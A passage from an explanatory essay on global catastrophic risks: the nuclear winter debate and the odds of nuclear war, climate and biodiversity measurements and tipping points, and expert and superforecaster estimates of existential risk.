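Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, ran for too short a time, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's team defended the wind speed and the duration, and ran further simulations with different amounts of fuel. They agreed that condensation needed more research. They also accepted that their fire was not a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings dominate there.

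A nuclear bomb can start a firestorm in a city, but it doesn't always. In 1945, Hiroshima, a city of wooden houses on flat ground, had a firestorm, while Nagasaki, which is hilly, burned without one.

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, tested how much the fuel matters. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) reports that when 10 kilograms of material burned on each square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms and a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Researchers would need to know how much there is to burn in modern cities to decide between these results, and nobody has measured this well.

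Condensation also affects how high the smoke rises. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, calculated that a dry plume would have to start at least 60 °C warmer than the surrounding air to reach the stratosphere. The dry plumes in their simulations were no more than about half that much warmer. By leaving out condensation, Reisner's team therefore omitted a process that firestorm smoke needs to reach the stratosphere. But moisture can also produce rain that washes out soot as it rises, and the National Academies list this as a major unknown.

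Real fires provide some evidence for each side. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere and rose further as sunlight heated it, as the theory predicts. But it contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, under half a per cent of the amount in Xia's smallest war. In 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of Asia. His forecast was wrong: the smoke stayed low, and its effects were mostly regional. But a burning oil well is a much smaller heat source than a burning city, so the fires were a poor test of nuclear winter.

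Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists' views have followed their employers' interests. University researchers tend to find severe cooling, which would make a nuclear first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. Scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to stress the uncertainty, as Teller did in the 1980s. The Livermore result fits this pattern poorly, because Livermore is a weapons laboratory and its researchers found that cooling was possible. Robock's group also has commitments, since its members campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, but knowing scientists' motives doesn't help to determine how much a city would burn.

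### The 2025 review and newer simulations

A National Academies committee worked through each step, from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and found that the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next. They are largest for the fires and their smoke, and for how people would respond. The committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no simulations and did not estimate how much any war would cool the planet, and Congress had excluded radioactive fallout from the committee's task. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios on different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

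The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a newer simulation, in which a small war cools the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 °C in its first year, and Russia by about 5 °C. The climate effects last about six years.

Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, used a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. They simulated the release of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot at heights of roughly 9 to 14 kilometres. More than two-thirds of it never rose above about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. With 12 million tonnes, the world warmed by about 0.4 °C in the first summer because the heated air above sent more warmth down to the surface. It then cooled for years. The soot may have disappeared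 quickly partly because they assumed that its particles attract water from the start, which lets rain remove them sooner.

The soot that does reach the stratosphere also leaves faster in this model. It falls to 37% of its peak in about three and a half years, compared with 8.7 years in the 2014 study *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*. Ten years after the peak, 6% would be left at the faster rate and 32% at the slower one.

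These disagreements matter most for small wars, which could cause a famine or hardly change the climate. A large war could cause a famine even if the soot estimates are much too high. If only a tenth of the soot from the largest war in Xia's study reached the stratosphere, the climate would be close to that in the second row of the table, where more than 900 million people starve if trade stops.

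### Would anyone survive?

In Xia's worst case, there would still be enough food for about 1.4 billion people. Robock and colleagues expect survivors mainly in Argentina, Australia and New Zealand, where the surrounding oceans would moderate the cooling. All three countries normally export so much food that they could feed their own people from a much smaller harvest. Most of the radioactivity would stay near the targets, although in the Exeter simulation about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually settled in the Southern Hemisphere.

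The survivors might do worse than in the simulation. Xia's team left out shortages of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, as well as extra ultraviolet light and the collapse of governments. Robock and colleagues also expect fleets of hungry refugees to head south. But Xia's team also left out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods such as seaweed and mushrooms, which could save many lives if people could produce them in time.

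Extinction would require much more than this. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive three thousand years ago. They would be scattered across several continents and many islands, and the sunlight would return within years. A war like the largest in Xia's study would almost certainly cause a collapse, but there is no known way it could kill everyone. Other effects may still be undiscovered, as nuclear winter was until the 1980s.

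A loss of habitability is even less likely. In the largest simulated war, the growth of plankton, on which nearly all sea life depends, fell by 37% but did not stop. Robock and colleagues expect the oceans to take decades to recover, and some parts to take centuries. Many species might die out, though the National Academies point out that ecologists have mostly studied gradual warming and have few models of sudden cooling.

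### The record since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Governments have set off more than 2,000 in tests, but in deserts, on remote islands and underground, where there was little to burn. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about nuclear winter.

Nuclear war may have come close on several occasions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some of those on board, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Other accounts are less dramatic.

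On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Hallam (2023), in *Darkness*, credits Petrov with preventing a world war "singlehandedly". This overstates his role, because he could not order a launch and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took it.

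In 2018 Seth Baum and colleagues listed 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. If each had carried a 5% chance of causing one, the chance of avoiding war in all 60 would have been about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been about 55%. The typical incident was therefore probably less dangerous than the most alarming accounts suggest, although a few may have been much more dangerous.

The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen by more than 80%. Robock and colleagues partly credit research on nuclear winter, their own field. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said that the prediction of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act, and Ronald Reagan mentioned it in an interview in 1985. But the end of the Cold War also had political and economic causes, and nobody can separate their effects from the effect of the research. The arms race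 had also gone on for decades before the warning.

Arms control has since weakened, though the number of nuclear-armed countries is still nine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads at the start of 2025, about 3,900 of them deployed. Nearly all nine countries are modernising or expanding their arsenals, according to Ross, and China's is growing quickly. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. More than 120 countries voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine has joined it.

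### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Two nuclear-armed sides have never fought a nuclear war, so researchers cannot calculate how often such wars occur from past cases. Robock said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that estimating the probability was "above my pay grade" because there are no data. Other researchers break the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each.

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in fifty years that could have set off such a crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three would do so, which gives 2% a year. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this use leads to full-scale war also at 10% to 50%. Multiplying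 these together gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The 6% has some historical basis, but the last two probabilities are judgements, and they account for the whole 25-fold range. The estimate also excludes wars that start in any other way.

In 2013, Anthony Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war by a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Their median was about 1%, but the range was 0.02% to 7%. Any of these figures would have to be multiplied by the chance that the war burned enough cities to change the climate.

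Eight decades without nuclear war do little to narrow the range. At a constant yearly chance of 0.02%, the chance of reaching 2026 without a full-scale nuclear war would have been 98%. At 0.5% it would have been 67%, so the record is evidence for the lower figure by only about three to two. Yet the chance of a full-scale war over the next century would be 2% at the lower figure and 39% at the higher. The record is stronger evidence against the top of Barrett's range, even allowing for survivorship bias, because at 7% a year the chance of 81 years without such a war would be about one in 360.

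## Warming, species loss and other damage measured today

A nuclear war may never happen, but people are already warming the planet and driving species extinct. Researchers can therefore measure how fast this damage is growing and compare it with how fast people are responding.

### The latest measurements

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 2025 people had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C compared with the average for 1850 to 1900. This warming is increasing by 0.27 °C a decade, equal to the fastest rate on record. The paper attributes the rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and a decline in the kinds of air pollution that cool the planet. Sulphur pollution reflects sunlight, so reducing it to prevent acid rain and lung disease has also removed some of its cooling effect.

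The measured temperature also varies with the weather. It was 1.55 °C above the same baseline in 2024 and 1.43 °C in 2025. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C, before the full effect of this year's El Niño. Forecasters expect this natural warming of the tropical Pacific to reach record strength by December.

Atmospheric carbon dioxide averaged 426.8 parts per million in 2025, 53% more than in 1750, according to the WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels will release 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025, partly because a conflict in Iran made oil scarce and expensive. Emissions from peat fires and damaged forests have more than offset this decrease, and total carbon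 dioxide emissions will reach 43.3 billion tonnes. That is more than in any earlier year, according to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026).

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, including methane and other gases, had the same warming effect as 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports. Warming normally has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the level UNEP gives. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8 °C under current policies, down from 3.1 °C a year earlier.

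### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues proposed limits to how far people can safely change the planet. They chose nine processes that keep conditions on Earth stable, such as the climate, the ozone layer and the flow of fresh water. Researchers now track each process with one or two measurements. They compare conditions with those of the Holocene, the 11,700 years since the last ice age, during which people developed farming and cities. They estimate the range in which a large or lasting change becomes likely, then set the boundary at the cautious end of that range and a high-risk line at the other end.

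For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 ppm and the high-risk line is 450 ppm. The concentration passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s. At the recent rate of increase, about 2.6 ppm a year, it would rise from 427.7 ppm in 2026 to 450 ppm around 2035.

People have now crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's annual *Planetary Health Check* (2026). We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) lists them as climate change, damage to living ecosystems, land use, fresh water, nutrient pollution, synthetic substances and ocean acidification. All seven are at their worst recorded levels. Only the other two, ozone loss and airborne particles, have improved over the past decade.

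Crossing a planetary boundary does not mean that collapse will follow. The concentration of carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 ppm nearly forty years ago. Since then, the world's population has grown from about five billion to more than eight billion, and food production per person has risen. Crossing the boundary caused no immediate collapse, though some of the harm may be still to come.

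In 2012 Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group, argued that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold. A river that runs dry in Spain does not bring rivers elsewhere closer to running dry, so a worldwide limit on water use is largely arbitrary. José Montoya and colleagues argued similarly in 2018 that species loss does harm steadily at every level. Defenders of the framework answer that they always meant the boundaries as cautious limits, not thresholds. If so, the number of crossed boundaries measures how far people have moved the planet from Holocene conditions, not how likely a civilisation is to fail.

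### Coral reefs

Some parts of the planet seem to have tipping points, levels of warming or other pressure beyond which a change keeps itself going even if the pressure stops increasing.

Corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissue. When the sea stays about 1 °C warmer than its usual summer maximum for several weeks, corals bleach, meaning they expel the algae and turn white. They recover if the water cools soon enough, but otherwise they starve. Seaweed then grows over the dead coral and makes it hard for young corals to settle.

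A badly bleached reef needs at least ten years to regrow even its fastest-growing corals. In 2018 Terry Hughes and colleagues found that severe bleaching struck a typical reef every 25 to 30 years in the early 1980s but every six years by 2016. A reef bleached that often keeps losing coral even if the heatwaves get no worse.

Heat strong enough to cause bleaching affected 21% of the world's reefs in 1998, 37% in 2010 and 68% between 2014 and 2017. Between January 2023 and September 2025 it affected about 84.4% of reef area, according to We Don't Have Time. These figures measure exposure to heat, and many of the exposed corals survived. But the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimated in 2018 that 70 to 90% of warm-water reefs would disappear at 1.5 °C of warming, and more than 99% at 2 °C.

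Tim Lenton's 2025 *Global Tipping Points Report* puts the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs at about 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. If the central estimate is right, the world has already passed it. The reef ecologist Peter Mumby thinks the report goes too far, because some corals are adapting to heat and some reefs might remain viable even at 2 °C.

About a quarter of marine species depend on reefs, and hundreds of millions of people rely on them for fish and protection from storms. Losing the reefs would do enormous harm, though most of the world's food supply would be unaffected.

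### The Atlantic overturning circulation

A second possible tipping point, in the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, would affect people far more. The circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. About 17 million cubic metres of water flow north every second, roughly eighty times the flow of the Amazon, and the heat it carries keeps north-western Europe mild.

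In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a very simple model why this flow might stop. Cold makes the northern water dense, which drives the circulation, while fresh water from rain and melting ice makes it lighter, which slows the circulation down. Let the flow *q* be 1 when no fresh water arrives, and let *s* be the amount by which fresher water slows it:

*q* = 1 − *s*

In a steady state, the circulation brings salt north as fast as the inflow of fresh water, *f*, dilutes it:

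*f* = *qs* = *q*(1 − *q*)

The right-hand side has a maximum of a quarter, when *q* is a half. So as more fresh water arrives, the flow weakens gradually to half its strength. If the inflow increases further, no steady northward flow is possible. The weaker current brings less salt, which weakens it further until it stops. In this model it restarts only after the inflow has dropped almost to zero.

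The real ocean is far more complicated, but a detailed climate model can behave the same way. René van Westen and colleagues (2024) slowly added fresh water to the ocean in such a model for more than 1,700 simulated years, until the circulation collapsed over about a century. In the model, several European cities became 5 to 15 °C colder. The collapse required many times more fresh water than Greenland's ice now releases. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that if a collapse were combined with 2.5 °C of warming, the world would lose more than half of the land suited to growing wheat and maize.

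Researchers do not know whether the Atlantic overturning circulation is already weakening. They have measured it continuously only since 2004, which is too short a time to separate a trend from natural variation. Caesar and colleagues (2018) inferred from a patch of cool water south of Greenland that the flow had weakened by about 15% since the middle of the twentieth century. Terhaar and colleagues (2025) instead used the exchange of heat between sea and air, and found no decline since the 1960s.

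Forecasts of when the circulation will collapse are even less reliable. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) looked for sea temperature fluctuations that were getting larger and slower, which often happens before a tipping point, and estimated that the collapse would come between 2025 and 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) repeated the calculation while allowing for gaps and errors in the data, and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

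The IPCC had medium confidence in 2021 that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) found that in 34 climate models, winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going even under extreme warming. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) found that in model runs continuing past 2100, the northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of high-emission runs and 25% of low-emission runs. The two results are compatible if a weak, shallow flow survives further south. Emissions this century might therefore commit later generations to a collapse.

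### Extinction rates and the "sixth mass extinction"

Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of one, a group of a million species loses one species a year on average. Fossils suggest that mammals normally lose about two species per million species-years.

Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues (2015) compared the normal extinction rate with the record for vertebrates, of which biologists had assessed about 39,000 species. At the normal rate, nine would be expected to die out between 1900 and 2014. The actual number, including species that are probably extinct, was 477, more than fifty times as many. The planetary boundary for extinction is 10 extinctions per million species-years, and common estimates of the present rate are around 100.

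Each of the five great mass extinctions killed at least three-quarters of species. Recorded losses today are still far below that, so calling them a sixth mass extinction is a prediction. At 100 extinctions per million species-years, three-quarters of species would be gone in about 14,000 years, which would be fast for a mass extinction but is longer than people have farmed.

In 2011 Barnosky and colleagues calculated that if every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that rate, mammals, birds and amphibians would each lose three-quarters of their species in about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out in the first century, the same loss would take about 900 to 2,300 years.

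Robert Cowie and colleagues (2022) think official lists miss most extinctions because they cover few invertebrates. Extrapolating from land snails, they estimated that 7.5 to 13% of all species have disappeared since 1500. Kristen Saban and John Wiens (2025) disagree. They studied 912 recorded extinctions and found that in many groups the rate peaked about a century ago. Most of those species lived on islands and died out because of rats, cats and other introduced animals, so they are a poor guide to extinctions on continents, where farming is now the greater threat. The lower rate since then may also reflect the earlier loss of the most vulnerable island species and the decades biologists often wait before declaring a species extinct.

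A species can also become scarce long before it dies out. WWF's *Living Planet Report* for 2024 found that monitored populations of vertebrates had shrunk by 73% on average since 1970. This average gives every population equal weight, so a fall from ten animals to one counts as much as a fall from a million to a hundred thousand, and the figure does not mean that 73% of animals have disappeared. Brian Leung and colleagues (2020) showed that the decline in an earlier version of this average depended on fewer than 3% of the populations. The rest showed no overall decline.

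### How bad could warming get?

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten colleagues, including Rockström and Lenton, argued that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's people along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They do not estimate its probability, but give several reasons to study it:

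- Greenhouse gases might cause more warming than expected, or trigger natural releases of carbon.
- Famine, war, disease and extreme weather could strike together and make one another worse.
- A weakened world might fail to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

Extreme heat is one way warming could lead to conflict. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. Under a scenario with fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion would by 2070, and the affected regions would include two countries with nuclear weapons.

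Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that extreme warming already gets too much attention. Many studies of climate damage had used scenarios in which coal use grows enormously, which no longer looks plausible. UNEP's estimate of 2.8 °C supports them on this point, since the most extreme of those scenarios led to more than 4 °C by 2100. But Kemp's team was also concerned about what a rise of about 3 °C would do to societies, and that cannot be learned from better emissions forecasts. No society has experienced such a climate, and economic models mostly extrapolate from small, local changes in temperature.

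Heat sets a firmer limit, because sweating stops cooling people when hot air is too humid. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7 °C of global warming would make some regions lethal at times, even for a healthy person resting in the shade. At 11 or 12 °C, the same would be true of most places where people now live. Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues (2016) estimated that burning about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly all usable fossil fuels, would cause 6.4 to 9.5 °C of warming. That could easily bring down civilisation, but it would leave cooler regions where people could survive.

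### A runaway greenhouse

The worst conceivable outcome is a runaway greenhouse, which would destroy all life. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas and causes further warming. Normally a hotter planet also radiates more heat, which stops the process. But once the air contains enough vapour, only its upper layers can radiate to space, and the heat they lose no longer rises with surface temperature. If the planet then absorbs more sunlight than it can radiate away as heat, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,100 °C.

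Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded in 2012 that people almost certainly could not cause a runaway greenhouse by emitting carbon dioxide. They expect one in about two billion years, as the Sun brightens. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and Goldblatt's team later put the threshold for a runaway at about 282. Extra carbon dioxide warms the surface but does not increase the sunlight reaching Earth. Goldblatt and Watson could not rule out a smaller jump to a much hotter climate, because scientists understand little about clouds in hot, steamy air.

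In the later study, Goldblatt and colleagues (2013) suggested that a runaway might be possible after all, at about a hundred times today's carbon dioxide. Ramses Ramirez and colleagues (2014) used similar data on water vapour and found that carbon dioxide alone could not cause one. The disagreement hardly matters for fossil fuels, because burning 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon would raise the concentration to about 2,800 ppm, less than seven times today's level, even if all of the carbon stayed in the air.

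### Clean energy, growth and recovering ecosystems

People are responding to the damage, and clean energy has spread faster than almost anyone expected. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by 90% between 2010 and 2024, and from new onshore wind farms by 70%. Low-carbon sources, including nuclear and hydroelectric power, supplied about 41% of the world's electricity in 2024, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use.

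Some economies now grow while their emissions fall, which economists call absolute decoupling. In 2025 the Global Carbon Project counted 35 such countries, about twice as many as ten years earlier. Part of a country's reduction might come from importing goods it used to make. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel (2023) allowed for this by counting the emissions from everything a country consumes, including imports. Eleven of the 36 rich countries they studied still achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019.

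Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model predicts this for rich countries, but the reductions were slow. At the rates they achieved, the eleven countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. Hickel, who favours shrinking wasteful parts of rich economies, takes this as evidence that cleaner growth is not enough. Someone more optimistic could reply that solar power and batteries have become much cheaper since 2019.

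Some ecosystems are recovering too. Humpback whales in the western South Atlantic increased from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000 after whaling ended. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2020 that conservation had prevented at least 28 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993. In the Brazilian Amazon, deforestation in 2025 was the lowest in eleven years. Worldwide, new forest growth absorbs about half as much carbon dioxide as permanent deforestation releases, according to the Global Carbon Project.

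### Is the response fast enough?

In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Emissions have almost stopped growing, but they would have to fall quickly to meet those goals. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, gives the cuts needed by 2035. The table compares these cuts with what countries have achieved. Its first two rows cover only carbon dioxide, and the last two cover all greenhouse gases.

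| Case | Change in emissions per year |
|---|---|
| World, previous decade | +1.7% |
| World, past decade | +0.3% |
| Vogel and Hickel's eleven countries, average | about −1.4% |
| Needed from 2025 to 2035 to stay below 2 °C | about −2.7% |
| Needed from 2025 to 2035 to return to 1.5 °C by 2100 | −5.7% |

UNEP now considers warming above 1.5 °C inevitable. Returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Excluding tree planting and similar traditional methods, people now remove less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

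The response is therefore too slow to meet the lower goal, and so far too slow to meet the higher one. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Cuts would still limit warming after a goal is missed, because warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. UNEP estimates that each 200 billion tonnes adds about 0.1 °C. If emissions fell in a straight line from today's level to zero over 50 years, people would release another 1,080 billion tonnes and add about 0.5 °C. If the decline took 100 years, they would add about 1.1 °C. Other gases would change these figures, and so would forests and oceans if they absorbed less carbon.

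### Why carbon is harder to control than CFCs

Industrial countries stopped making CFCs 22 years after the first warning. The IPCC published its first assessment of global warming in 1990, and 36 years later emissions have not clearly peaked. Burning fossil fuels has released more carbon dioxide since that assessment than in all the years before it.

Fossil fuels have far more uses than CFCs had. They run power stations, vehicles, heating and steelworks all over the world. No single substitute can replace them in all these uses, and the owners of existing plants and vehicles lose money if they scrap them early. Fossil fuels cause about 73% of greenhouse gas emissions, according to Forster and colleagues, and most of the rest comes from farming and cleared land.

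Most of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide occurs within about ten years of its release, but much of it persists for centuries, and ice sheets keep melting for even longer. A government that cuts emissions pays immediately for benefits that go mainly to other countries and later generations.

Cheap clean energy reduces this problem but has not yet removed it. A country that saves money by switching to solar power has a reason to switch whatever other countries do. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the growth in energy demand this year, but coal emissions still rose by 0.6%. The Global Carbon Project concludes that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline in fossil emissions.

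## Experts' estimates of the risk

Measurements show how fast people are damaging the planet, but not how likely the damage is to end in collapse or extinction. Some philosophers, scientists and forecasters have given numerical estimates of those chances, based on their own judgement of the evidence.

### Ord, Rees and the Oxford survey

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He gave about one in 1,000 each to climate change, nuclear war and "other environmental damage", a category that includes overpopulation, the loss of species and running out of critical resources. His figures for AI and engineered pandemics were far higher, at one in 10 and one in 30. He also gave one in 30 to unforeseen dangers and one in 50 to a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent tyranny. These entries add up to about 19%,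 a little more than his total of one in six, partly because he rounded them. The three environmental entries make up less than 2% of that sum, while AI and engineered pandemics make up about 70%.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, describes even that range as surprisingly precise for such a subject. One reader replied that the range simply reflects rounding to the nearest power of ten, which can cause an error of up to a factor of about three. The post also suggests that one in 1,000 may be too high for other environmental damage, since it equals the figure for nuclear war and is ten times the figure for natural pandemics, but acknowledges that it has no real argument for this.

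Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer heading for the highest of the standard scenarios, and the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. The middle of the range hardly changed, but the top fell, and most of the existential risk had come from there. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, a probable arms race and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on arms reduction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much.

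Ord agreed that no known effect of a nuclear war with current arsenals could kill everyone, so his risk estimate of one in 1,000 must be mostly an allowance for undiscovered effects.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation at most a 50% chance of surviving to 2100. His estimate is much gloomier than Ord's, but it also covers collapses from which people could recover, so both could be right.

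In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, including 5% for AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. They thought a nuclear war that killed at least a billion people was ten times as likely as one that killed everyone. The published results include no figure for climate change.

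### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a far more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of predicting political and economic events unusually well. The other 80 were specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons, climate, disease, AI and existential risk in general. Over four months they made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

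Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and they would have to wait decades to be rewarded for predictions about 2100. So for questions about the years after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted one another's answers and scored better the closer they came. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports that people who were good at this gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only by predicting one another well, and they are a small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

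The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. In percentage points, the two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

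Participants argued for four months, with money for those who persuaded others, but few changed their minds. People who share all their evidence and weigh it well should move closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), thought that people had spread their efforts too thinly over 59 questions. Another reason was that about half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

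The groups mostly agreed where good historical data existed, and gave similar forecasts of global warming, for instance. They differed mainly about events that have never happened.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

Some of the tournament's questions had answers by 2025, and the organisers hoped these would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) examined 38 of these questions. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

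Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes of it. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median specialist 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%.

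The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest, so the check did not help settle the disagreement about extinction. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The table sets Ord's figures beside the superforecasters' medians. The published tournament figures include none for climate change or other environmental damage.

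| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.05% |
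| All causes | 17% | 1% | 9% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear war the most likely cause of a catastrophe. It made up 44% of their estimated risk of catastrophe from all causes, but only 7% of their estimated risk of extinction. They expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. Not all of the nuclear risk is environmental, though in the wars that Xia's team simulated, famine killed many times more people than the explosions did.

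The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from individual causes add up to less than half of their 1% total. Environmental damage might account for some of the rest, though the gap may only mean that people answer differently when a question covers all causes at once.

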